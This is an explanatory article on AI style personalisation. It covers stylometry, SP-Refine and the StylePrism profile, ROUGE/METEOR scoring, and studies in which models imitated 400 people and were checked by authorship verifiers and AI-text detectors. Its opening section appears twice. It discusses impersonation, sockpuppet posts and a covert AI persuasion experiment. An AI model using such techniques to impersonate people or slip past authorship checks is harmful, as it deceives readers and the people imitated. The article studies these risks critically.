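# Personalising AI-written messages to a person's writing style: what it achieves and the risks of using it to persuade

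## Whose style is copied, and what writing style is

Style personalisation means making a language model write in a particular person's style. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By default, it tends to write in a generic style. A person's writing style consists of the habits of wording, syntax, punctuation and layout that recur in their texts whatever the subject. Given some of that person's emails or forum posts, the model can come closer to their style. People use this to get help with their own letters. It is also useful to anyone who wants to persuade, since readers may respond differently to a message that sounds like a friend or like themselves.

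Suppose Nadia wants her neighbour Tom to email the town council about the library. She asks a model for a short message, and the model could write it in any of these styles:

- Nadia's own: "Hi Tom, hope you're well! The council votes on Thursday on keeping the library open until nine, and I was wondering if you could email them before then? Thanks so much, Nadia"
- Tom's: "council votes thurs on keeping the library open til 9. can you email them before then. cheers, nadia"
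- That of Margaret Okafor, a retired librarian whom Tom trusts: "Dear Tom, On Thursday the council votes on keeping the library open until nine. Do please email them before then. Yours, M. Okafor"
- That of the neighbourhood forum: "PSA!! Council votes Thurs on keeping the library open til 9. Email them before then, folks"

The news and the request are the same in every case, but who gains and who could be deceived changes.

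When the model copies Nadia's style, she saves a few minutes and Tom gets a message she would have signed anyway. At most, he could misjudge how much effort she put in. That hardly matters for a note about a library, but it matters more for wedding vows or an apology letter. Both were among the tasks in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 81 people edited AI-written drafts. The paper cites an online discussion in which some people find AI-assisted vows "icky" or careless, while others see no difference from adapting sample vows. The first group has a point, at least about apologies, and I think most recipients would agree, because an apology partly conveys that someone bothered to write it.

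## Whose style is copied, and what writing style is

Style personalisation means making a language model write in a particular person's style. Style here means the habits of wording, syntax, punctuation and layout that recur in a person's texts whatever the subject. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By default it tends to write generically, but it can come closer to a person's style when given some of their emails or forum posts. People use this to get help with their own letters. It is also useful for persuasion, since readers may respond differently to a message that sounds like a friend or like themselves.

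Suppose Nadia wants her neighbour Tom to email the town council about the library. She asks a model for a short message, and the model could write it in any of these styles:

- Nadia's own: "Hi Tom, hope you're well! The council votes on Thursday on keeping the library open until nine, and I was wondering if you could email them before then? Thanks so much, Nadia"
- Tom's: "council votes thurs on keeping the library open til 9. can you email them before then. cheers, nadia"
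- That of Margaret Okafor, a retired librarian whom Tom trusts: "Dear Tom, On Thursday the council votes on keeping the library open until nine. Do please email them before then. Yours, M. Okafor"
- That of the neighbourhood forum: "PSA!! Council votes Thurs on keeping the library open til 9. Email them before then, folks"

The news and the request stay the same throughout. Who gains, and who could end up deceived, does not.

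When the model copies Nadia, she saves a few minutes and Tom gets a message she would have signed anyway. He could be misled only about how much effort she made, which hardly matters for a note about a library but matters more for wedding vows or an apology letter. Both were among the tasks in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, for which Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI-written drafts. They cite an online discussion in which some people find AI-assisted vows "icky" or careless, while others see no difference from adapting sample vows. The objection seems stronger for apologies, since an apology partly conveys that someone bothered to write it.

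When Nadia sends Tom a message written in his own style, she is mirroring him, and she gains if he warms to it. Tom still knows who sent the message and what she wants, but he probably doesn't know that it was designed to feel easy to read. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, describe a stronger version, in which a model trained on a user's writing suggests sentences as the user types. The suggestions feel like things the user would have said anyway, so the user may accept a thought that isn't their own. Chaudhary and Penn argue that such systems could have this effect, but do not test it.

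The Okafor message is impersonation. It wrongs Tom, who believes a trusted librarian has written to him, and Okafor, whose reputation is used to support a cause without her knowledge. With her consent it would be ghostwriting, and only Tom would be misled. People wrote as someone else long before computers. Percy Shelley wrote the preface to *Frankenstein* as if he were Mary Shelley, and Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, think this probably helped convince some readers that he had written the whole novel.

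Community style, the way of writing typical of a forum or group, doesn't belong to any one person, so no individual like Okafor can object to being copied. Imitating it helps Nadia little if she already belongs to the forum, but it helps an outsider a lot because the post seems to come from a member. An outsider with ten accounts can pass for ten different members.

### Changing the style or changing the argument

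People often confuse personalising style with content tailoring, which means choosing arguments to fit what the writer knows or guesses about the reader. Nadia's and Tom's versions of the library message differ only in style. Tom's drops the pleasantries, the capitals and the question mark, but it gives him no new reason to care. With content tailoring, Nadia could keep her own style and change only the argument, writing "Your girls could do their homework there after swimming!" to a father and "You could read the papers there after supper!" to a pensioner.

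Copying a style requires samples of someone's writing, while tailoring an argument requires facts about the reader, such as age, politics or personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) tested iPhone ads that a model had written for people high or low in extraversion. Because the model tailored the content of the ads, a good result for them is not evidence that copying a reader's punctuation would also work.

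Experiments can accidentally vary content along with style. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each chat with one of eight charity chatbots that differed in "linguistic" personality. But they instructed the pessimistic bots to dwell on loss and death, and the optimistic ones on success stories. Any difference in how people responded to them could therefore be due to tone or content.

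Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, kept the content constant while comparing styles. They had one model summarise a text that a person had written, then asked another to write a new text from the summary in that person's style. The original and the imitation therefore cover the same content, and most of the remaining differences between them are in style.

### What makes a style recognisable

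A thought can usually be worded in several ways. Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated 2026) gives the example of "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her". A writer who keeps making the same choices among such alternatives becomes recognisable. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, consists largely of counting those choices.

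The most useful things to count are ordinary features such as function words and punctuation marks. Function words are the small grammatical words, such as "the", "of", "and", "but" and "would", while content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry the subject. In an experiment Wang describes, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts, and a program had to decide which of two students had written a given text. Using only 60 function words, it was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it was right 88.1% of the time.

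Punctuation also helped in a harder test with forty newspaper columnists. A program that counted common words picked the right author 45% of the time, and adding punctuation raised this to 61%. Sentence length is much less reliable on its own. In Wang's survey, one of two Greek journalists wrote longer sentences than the other about culture but shorter ones about politics. Openings and closings ("Hi Tom", "cheers") are layout features, like paragraph length and signatures. In one set of comparisons between five authors, layout features raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, though in a study of three email writers they added only a few points. They also don't carry over well to other kinds of writing, since a person's email greeting doesn't help in recognising their essays.

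Function words such as "of" and "but" identify an author better than topic words such as "library". Topic words change with the subject, so two people who write about the library look alike, and one person who writes about the library and then football looks like two people. Function words appear in nearly every text on any subject, and often enough for a program to estimate how frequently someone uses them. The classic case is *The Federalist Papers*, a series of essays in favour of the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were arguing for the same thing, so the subject could not separate them. As Suddaby and Ross recount, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of 70 function words to work out which of the two had written twelve disputed papers.

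Function words carry some information about topic. In the Greek newspaper articles, four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the subject. But when the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral to topic, a program could no longer tell culture from politics (its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 49%), while its accuracy at telling the authors apart fell only from 96% to 93%. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained only on content words also picked up some of an author's style, as did models trained only on function words.

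All of these counts need a fair amount of text. One study in Wang's survey put the minimum for reliable attribution of English novels at about 5,000 words, and Nadia's message has about 30. A friend of Tom's needs only the lower case and the "cheers" to recognise his writing. An imitation can therefore convince a person without matching the writer's style on a program's measures. Baumler and colleagues found something similar. Their participants felt that the drafts they had edited represented their style as well as their unaided writing did, although a similarity measure still placed those drafts closer to AI text.

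### How a model takes on a style, and how to check the result

The simplest method is in-context prompting, which means putting instructions or sample texts into the model's input. For example, Nadia pastes in five old emails, says what the new one should cover, and asks for the same style. This does not change the model, so her style does not carry over to other users.

She could instead supply a style profile, a written description that a person or another model has drawn up from her texts, such as "opens with a pleasantry, likes exclamation marks, turns requests into questions". A profile is short, and she can read and correct it. But much of a personal style is hard to put into words. For example, few people could say how often they write "but".

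Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on chosen texts, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it predicts. Wang and colleagues decided against it in their study because most users can supply too few samples to train on and keeping a separate model for every user is expensive. These objections are weaker for a novelist who has written many books.

To check whether the output resembles its author's writing, researchers borrow tools from the study of disputed texts. Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidates. In one study that Wang cites, the same method was right about 80% of the time with two candidates and about 11% with 145. If a program has to pick someone from the list, picking Nadia means only that the text looks more like hers than like anyone else's on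 the list. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, without a list of candidates.

Many newer systems do either job with an authorship embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text. The models that compute embeddings are trained to produce similar lists for texts by the same author. LUAR, which Baumler and colleagues used, is one such model.

If a model that measures style similarity is trained on examples by different authors from unrelated discussions, it can separate them by subject and learn little about style. Wang describes a model trained this way on Reddit posts. It scored 0.79 at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the different authors came from the same conversation, it scored 0.58. A high similarity score may therefore mean that an imitation has copied the author's favourite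 subjects.

### How to tell whether a text persuaded anyone

The standard way to measure persuasion is to compare attitudes with those of a control group, because people's stated opinions shift for many reasons. Researchers randomly choose who reads the message, and everyone else reads nothing or something irrelevant. Both groups then rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. If Nadia's readers average 60 on later library hours and the control group averages 55, the message raised agreement by five points. Without the control group, Nadia might credit her message with a shift caused by a story in the local paper.

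People can agree with a statement without acting on it, so some researchers measure behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers by how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions. In their second experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with an AI about something neutral.

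They also found no correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures. Of eight strategies, filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. One likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions could miss these existing supporters entirely.

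On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where a covert experiment with AI-written comments has also taken place, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view has changed publicly replies with a delta (Δ). Deltas are useful evidence because they are judgements of real arguments by the people those arguments were aimed at. However, there is no control group, and the people who post there have volunteered to hear opposing arguments.

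A language model can't stand in for those people either. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models replies from the forum and asked which had changed the poster's view. The models' agreement with the real deltas ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

An easier alternative is to ask readers how persuasive a text is. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did this with political ads from Facebook and found that the match between an ad and a reader's personality predicted the rating. But a rating is an opinion about the text, and readers can call a text very persuasive when they already agreed with it or are guessing at its effect on other people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that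 such ratings may overstate success, partly because people give the answer that seems desirable.

Readers' ratings of a message don't always match its effect on their opinions. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that readers of tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but their opinions moved no further than those of people who read an untailored message.

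In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. After learning about the sensors, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its side about as much as before. The sample is tiny, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness could explain the lower ratings. In the charity study by Genç and colleagues, people trusted the pessimistic bots less but still tended to donate more.

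Ratings may not help in choosing between two messages, even if the people who rate a message highly also tend to be the people it persuades. Some readers give every text a high mark and shift their views a little whatever they read. They would produce that correlation even if the text with the higher average rating persuaded people less.

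## Prompting a model with a person's past texts: the SP-Refine method

When Nadia pastes old emails into a model's input, she has to choose which ones. Someone with thousands of emails would rather have a program choose, and a company that offers the feature to millions of users has to automate the choice. The standard method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to retrieve the past texts most relevant to the new task and put them in the prompt before the model writes. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) extends this method with SP-Refine, in which the model also writes a profile of the person's style and revises its draft to match.

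### From subject lines to whole reviews

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) set out the recipe in *LaMP*, along with a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks). Like Wang and colleagues, they ruled out fine-tuning a model for each user as too expensive. They also decided against pasting a person's whole history into the prompt, since it might not fit, would cost more to process and would mostly be irrelevant.

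LaMP has seven short tasks. In three, a model predicts a choice, such as how many stars someone will give a product. In the other four, it writes a headline, a research paper's title, an email subject line or a paraphrase of a tweet. Retrieval improved the results by 12.2% on average with an off-the-shelf model, and by 23.5% with a model fine-tuned to use the retrieved texts.

Much of that gain may have little to do with personal style. On subject lines, the fine-tuned model scored 0.379 without any example, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the real subject line. With a random email from anyone's archive in the prompt, it scored 0.473. A random email by the email's author raised this only to 0.486, while a relevant email by that author raised it to 0.586. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what a subject line looks like and from giving it related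 emails, which probably mention the same projects. Examples of the author's writing on other topics added very little.

In *LongLaMP*, Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) had models write longer texts: emails, abstracts of research papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. Each test case consists of a task, the person's earlier texts and the text the person actually wrote. For a review, the task gives the model the star rating, a description of the product and the reviewer's summary. Retrieval usually improved the scores of the two models they prompted, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2.

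Adding a person's past texts to the prompt doesn't always help. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), a model scored 0.2056 on LongLaMP's abstracts without personalisation, and 0.2020 and 0.2035 with two retrieval methods. Researchers still use the method as a standard starting point, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues did in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026). *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) took an early step towards style profiles by adding a model-written summary of the user's history to the retrieved texts.

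### How a program picks the relevant texts

Suppose Tom wants a model to write a review of his new travel kettle in his style. The program first turns the task and each of his old reviews into an embedding. Patel and colleagues use a model called Contriever to do this. Unlike authorship embeddings, Contriever's embeddings place texts about similar things close together.

The program then compares the embeddings with a dot product: it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but in an example with three, the kettle task might be (3, 1, 0), Tom's toaster review (2, 1, 1) and his review of a novel (0, 1, 3). The toaster review scores 3×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 7 and the novel review scores 3×0 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 1, so the program ranks the toaster review higher. Patel and colleagues keep the four texts with the highest scores.

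This calculation does not measure how typical a text is of Tom's style. If his most characteristic text is the review of the novel, the prompt for writing about the kettle will probably not include it.

### SP-Refine step by step

In LongLaMP's prompts, the samples come with a brief instruction such as "Following the given patterns", and the model has to work out which patterns matter. SP-Refine makes this analysis explicit in four steps, each a single request to the same model.

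Tom's task is to review an £18 travel kettle. He gives it four stars and supplies a summary, "for the caravan, boils fast, stiff lid". Here are two of the four (invented) reviews that the program retrieves:

- "got this toaster for the shed. hot enough to do crumpets. lever sticks a bit. 4 stars cos it was a tenner"
- "got this torch for walking the dog. bright enough to find him. strap is rubbish. 3 stars cos of the strap"

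**Step 1: extract the style.** The model reads the samples and fills in a form called StylePrism. The form has 28 aspects of style in seven categories: word choice, syntax, discourse markers (such as typical openings and transitions), structure, tone, formatting, and how the style changes or persists across tasks. For each aspect the model describes a pattern and quotes evidence for it. For 22 of them it also lists what to avoid. If the samples don't show a pattern, it has to write "not observable from samples". Part of Tom's profile might look like this:

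| Aspect | Pattern | Evidence | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening moves | What he bought the thing for | "got this toaster for the shed" | Greetings, specifications |
| Intensifiers and modifiers | Faint praise with "enough" | "bright enough to find him" | "really", "great" |
| Sentence length | About five words | "strap is rubbish" | Long joined sentences |
| Closing moves | Stars, then a reason with "cos" | "4 stars cos it was a tenner" | Recommendations |
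| Emphasis and capitalisation | No capitals | Both reviews | |

The quotations let Tom check the model's description of his style. If the description includes a liking for exclamation marks, he can look for one in the quoted text. StylePrism leaves out how often he uses each function word, but four short reviews would be too few to estimate this anyway.

**Step 2: write a draft from the samples.** The model doesn't see the profile yet. The prompt tells it to work out the author's habits silently, write the text, check it against the samples and return only the final version. Tom gets:

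"Got this kettle for the caravan. The lid is stiff, but it boils fast. 4 stars because it was only £18."

**Step 3: revise and score.** Now the model receives the samples, the profile and the draft. It rewrites the draft to fit every part of the profile that applies, without changing or adding facts:

"got this kettle for the caravan. it's quick enough to boil, although the lid sticks a bit. 4 stars because it was only £18"

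The model then scores this version from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting, and lists the main problems. Here syntax might get a 2, because the model wrote one long sentence where Tom would have written two. Vocabulary might get a 3, because Tom writes "cos" and the model didn't. The other three might get a 4 or 5.

**Step 4: fix the weak points.** The model repairs whatever scored 1 or 2, then improves anything that scored 3, and leaves the rest alone:

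"got this kettle for the caravan. quick enough to boil. lid sticks a bit. 4 stars cos it was only £18"

That sounds like Tom, partly because "sticks a bit" is copied from the toaster review. Patel and colleagues warn that generated text can repeat whole sentences from a person's earlier documents and contain invented figures, so someone should check for both.

### What ROUGE and METEOR measure

Patel and colleagues used three measures to compare each generated text with the reference, the text that the person had actually written. ROUGE-1, as *PLUME* (2026) defines it, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the generated text. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

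METEOR is more forgiving about wording. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed it to evaluate machine translation. It first matches identical words, then words with the same stem ("boil" and "boils"), then synonyms. P is the share of the generated text's words that have a match, and R is the share of the reference's words that have one. METEOR combines them with most of the weight on R:

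F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then applies a penalty for scattered matches. A program groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are next to each other and in the same order in both texts. The penalty is 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³, and the final score is F × (1 − penalty).

Suppose Tom had actually written "it boils fast enough. lid is stiff though". The middle of the model's first draft was "The lid is stiff, but it boils fast", and the middle of its final version was "quick enough to boil. lid sticks a bit". All three passages have eight words, so P and R are equal. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, as ROUGE programs usually do, the first draft shares six words with Tom's text: "lid", "is", "stiff", "it", "boils" and "fast". ROUGE-1 is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. The longest series of shared words in the same order has three words, so ROUGE-L is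 3/8. For METEOR, F is 0.75 and the six matches form two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02, and the score is 0.74.

The final version shares only the words "enough" and "lid" with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2/8. METEOR also matches "boil" with "boils" and "quick" with "fast", giving four matches in three chunks. F is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.21, so the METEOR score is 0.39.

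| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Final version | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Both versions give the same facts, and the final one sounds more like Tom, but it scores lower on every measure. The measures give no credit for the lower case and short sentences. METEOR even gives credit for writing "quick" instead of "fast", although such word choices are part of a person's style. This makes sense for translation, where meaning matters most, but it makes METEOR a poor guide to whether Tom would have put it that way.

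These measures also give every word the same weight. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each word depends on the person by comparing the probability a model assigns it with and without that person's information in the prompt. In one of their examples, a Reddit user habitually starts posts with "No joke". Those two words reveal far more about the user than "music" does in a post about music, but ROUGE weights all three equally.

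Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested the measures by having a model write two texts for the same request, one with a sample of a person's writing in the prompt and one without. They checked whether each measure rated the personalised text as closer to something the person had written. Guessing would be right half the time. Over 636 cases, METEOR was right 54.7% of the time, ROUGE-L 63.1%, and the best language model they used as a judge 67.8%.

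Two embeddings designed to capture style also did poorly, at 55.8% and 57.5%, so the problem isn't unique to ROUGE. The model may have barely changed its style when given the sample, which would have left little for any measure to detect.

### How well SP-Refine did

Patel and colleagues tested SP-Refine on LongLaMP's three public tasks, with 4,560 abstracts, 1,822 reviews and 2,452 Reddit posts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano wrote the texts. The researchers compared SP-Refine with the standard recipe, using the same four samples for both, on three measures for each task and model, which made 27 comparisons.

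SP-Refine scored higher in 25 of the 27 comparisons, and the average gain across all 27 was 10.2%. The average was 14.9% with DeepSeek, 11.5% with GPT and 4.4% with Grok. The largest gain was in GPT's METEOR score on reviews, which rose from 0.189 to 0.256. SP-Refine scored lower only on METEOR with Grok, for reviews and Reddit posts.

GPT-5.4-nano also compared each text with the reference and scored its style from 1 to 5. SP-Refine beat the standard recipe in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but only by 0.21 points on average. The scores were also low in absolute terms, with SP-Refine getting between 2.13 and 2.28 on Reddit posts. These scores call for some caution because the judge is a language model, it is one of the three that wrote the texts, and SP-Refine revises its drafts on the same five criteria that the judge uses.

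To find out which parts of the method mattered, Patel and colleagues ran versions with parts removed. One kept only step 2, so the model saw the samples, worked out the style without stating it, and wrote the text in a single call. In another, the model wrote from the profile without seeing the samples. The table gives the simple average of each version's nine scores across the models and tasks.

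| Method | Calls to the model | ROUGE-L | Judged style (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | 1 | 0.148 | 2.25 |
| Random texts by the same person | 1 | 0.154 | 2.35 |
| Standard recipe, relevant texts | 1 | 0.174 | 2.46 |
| Profile only | 2 | 0.171 | 2.66 |
| Single call with silent style inference | 1 | 0.189 | 2.64 |
| SP-Refine | 4 | 0.191 | 2.67 |

The single call gets nearly all of SP-Refine's gain with a quarter of the calls. It uses the same samples as the standard recipe, so the improvement from 0.174 to 0.189 comes from a better prompt, which tells the model to look for habits of style and check its work. The profile and the two revisions add almost nothing on average. I think most people who want help with a review should use the single call.

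Revision raised the judge's formatting score for DeepSeek's reviews from 2.31 to 3.37, but it lowered DeepSeek's ROUGE and METEOR scores in eight of nine comparisons. Patel and colleagues suggest that rewriting a good draft to fit the profile replaces words the draft already shared with the reference, as happened in the example of Tom's kettle.

When Grok and GPT wrote reviews, their formatting scores stayed below 2 even after revision, but they scored 2.84 and 3.36 when writing from the profile alone. One possible reason is that the prompt shows each sample with labels such as "Rating" and "Product", which a model may copy into its own review. A model that sees only the profile has no labelled reviews to copy.

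Writing from the profile alone scored worse than SP-Refine in all 27 comparisons. Patel and colleagues conclude that a profile can guide a revision but can't replace the samples. That is right if the aim is to get close to what the person wrote, but the comparisons are weak evidence that a profile fails to convey style. They all use ROUGE or METEOR, which measure how closely the wording matches a reference text. The samples are about similar subjects to the new text, so removing them takes away words that the reference is likely to contain, whoever wrote it. On judged style, the profile alone did about as well as the full method (2.66 against 2.67). It did worse on vocabulary and often better on formatting.

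More revision probably wouldn't help much either. Patel and colleagues let the model see the reference while it revised and told it not to copy. ROUGE-L rose by 0.07 to 0.13 with DeepSeek and Grok. However, the model was largely copying, since 57% of DeepSeek's abstracts then shared a run of eight words with the reference that appeared in neither the task nor the samples, compared with 13% for the single call. When the researchers removed the reference but kept the rest of the revision prompt, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.014.

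### What a profile predicts and what it misses

The model builds the profile before it sees the reference, so the reference can be used to test the profile. Patel and colleagues ran this test by hand for an abstract, a music review and a Reddit post. Three texts are too few to measure how often profiles are right, but they do show what kinds of habits a model picks up.

Some of the predictions were specific. For the abstract, the profile correctly predicted the order of problem, method, evaluation and results, the phrase "In this paper" and the exact words "is carried out using". It predicted an average sentence length of 24 words, and the actual average was 25.5. For the music reviewer, it included the sign-off "[2008 hyperbolium dot com]", which appeared word for word in the new review. Such details help the reviewer, but they would help an impersonator just as much, since a regular reader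 might take the sign-off as proof of who wrote the review. Patel and colleagues say that style profiles should count as personal data.

All three writers also departed from their profiles. The music reviewer left out the fractional star rating that the profile listed as a fingerprint. The Reddit user wrote suggestions in ordinary sentences instead of the predicted numbered list. The abstract's author ended on practical applications instead of the predicted claim about performance, and used "we propose" and "we derive" although the profile predicted no personal pronouns.

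Patel and colleagues say these departures occur because people's style varies from one document to the next. I agree that this is most of the explanation. Tom might write a long, angry review if the kettle started a fire in his caravan, and a model couldn't predict that from four calm reviews of small appliances.

But in the case of "we", the profile was also at fault. The model listed "no personal pronouns" as a pattern, but the evidence it quoted was "We previously showed", which came from two nearly identical samples. It had therefore been given only three different abstracts, and its rule contradicted one of them. It also made smaller mistakes, giving the lengths of two quoted sentences as 12 and 19 words when they have 13 and 21, and treating the dashes that the researchers had put between samples as part of the author's formatting. The author would have caught the mistake about "we"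 in seconds, but in these experiments nobody read the profile before it was used in the next step.

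## Imitating 400 everyday authors, and letting people edit the draft themselves

ROUGE and METEOR measure shared wording, so a high score doesn't show that a text would pass as its author's. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly, using programs trained to recognise authors. They had six models imitate 400 ordinary people: 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users, 50 journalists and 150 employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails became public during the investigation into its collapse. Famous writers would have been easier to imitate because a model's training data contains so much of their work.

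For each imitation, the model received five randomly chosen texts by the author, a summary of another of their texts, the genre and a target length. The researchers instructed it to match the author's tone, word choice and sentence structure, but didn't point out any particular habits. If Tom were one of the authors, a model would get five of his emails and a summary such as "The sender asks a friend to sign a leaving card by Friday". The researchers would then compare the model's email with the one Tom sent. Each model wrote about 40,000 texts this way.

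### Four ways to check an imitation

Wang and colleagues used authorship attribution and verification. An attribution program picked the five most likely authors from a list of 50 to 150, and the imitation counted as a success if the person being imitated was among them. A verification program compared the imitation with the author's original text on the same content and predicted whether the same person had written both. The researchers also ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

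The remaining test used a style model of each author, built from measurements of their texts, such as how often they use certain categories of words. The researchers calculated how far each imitation was from the author's usual measurements with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x lists the new text's measurements and μ lists the author's average for each one. S is a table of how much each measurement varies across the author's texts and which measurements rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, works like dividing by the author's normal variation.

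Suppose the style model has only two unrelated measurements, sentence length and use of "but". Tom's sentences average 6 words, with a standard deviation of 2 from text to text. He uses "but" once per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An imitation averages 10 words a sentence and uses "but" 2.5 times per 100 words. Its sentence length is 2 standard deviations from Tom's average and its use of "but" is 3, so D = √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The extra "but"s count for more than the longer sentences because Tom's use of "but" varies less. If Tom's longer sentences also tended to contain more commas, S would keep the formula from counting the length and the commas as two separate differences.

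All four tests worked reasonably well on human-written text. The verification programs were right about 88–91% of the time, and the attribution programs ranked the right author in their top five 80–96% of the time. GPTZero classified at least 99% of the texts as human.

### Why news scored so well

The verification results differed greatly by genre. The table shows how often the programs classified an imitation and the original as having the same author. The ranges with samples cover all six models, and the ranges without samples cover the four that Wang and colleagues also ran that way.

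| Genre | Five samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

With five samples, models get almost perfect scores for imitating journalists and office workers. News articles scored 93–94% even when the model had only the summary and had seen nothing by the journalist, so most of that score can't come from copying the journalist's style.

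The most likely explanation is again subject matter. If one reporter covers gold mines and another covers banks, a program may accept any article about gold as the mining reporter's work. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* that many current attribution methods have this weakness and fail when an author changes subject.

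It is fairer to compare genres by how much the writing samples added to the scores. For the four models scored both with and without samples, the gain was 2–4 percentage points for news, about 11 for emails, 6–13 for Reddit and 7–11 for blogs. News had little room to improve, but the gains for blogs and emails were roughly similar. Most of the big differences between genres existed before the model had seen any of the author's writing.

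Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite someone else's text in the target's style, so the content no longer came from the target and could not help the imitation. They also used Enron emails, along with text messages and tweets, and tried four kinds of prompt. The imitations did not get past established verification methods in any of the three genres. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

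GPT-4o scored 96% on Enron emails in the study of 400 authors. The studies used different verification programs, but the difference in their results suggests that much of that score came from comparing two emails with the same content.

Zeng and Nini also recount a case of impersonation without AI. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons, so he did the same. Forensic linguists could still tell his emails from hers because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes. It is much easier for an imitator to notice that someone likes a punctuation mark than to work out where they use it.

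### How bad the blog imitations were

The low blog scores seem to reflect bad imitations, at least by the standard of the verification programs. The programs were right about 91% of the time on pairs of human blog posts, 40% of which had the same author. Even if every mistake had been a missed same-author pair, the programs would have accepted about 78% of the same-author pairs, but they accepted at most 21% of the imitations.

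The style models give a more favourable result. In a follow-up with three of the AI models, blog imitations were closer to the right author's style model than to other authors' 83% of the time, compared with 82% for genuine blog posts. This is compatible with the less favourable result, because an imitation can be closer to the right author than to the others and still be far from that author's style. The AI models apparently shifted their blog imitations towards the right author's style without matching it.

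Attribution is also a relative test, and the samples clearly helped with it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the right blogger ranked in the top five for 44% of imitations written with samples, 20% of those written without, and 96% of genuine posts. For emails, the figures were 60%, 29% and 80%.

GPTZero usually recognised the imitations as AI text. With five samples, 54% of Gemini's emails passed as human, compared with 17% of GPT-4o's. In the other genres, fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's texts passed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector may be tuned to OpenAI's models, so these figures are a poor way to compare models.

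No human readers took part, which matters for persuasion and fraud, where an imitation only has to convince a person.

### Which samples to give the model

Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten and found that the scores hardly changed. So Nadia could probably get most of the benefit by pasting in two emails. But this result doesn't show what effect hundreds of texts would have, which is closer to the number fine-tuning needs.

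Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text often gave worse results than choosing them at random. The table below gives the averages for the three models in the follow-up, with random samples first and same-topic samples second.

| Genre | Verification | Attribution (top five) | Closer to right style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 96% → 92% | 90% → 81% | 60% → 61% |
| Emails | 95% → 81% | 69% → 36% | 72% → 70% |
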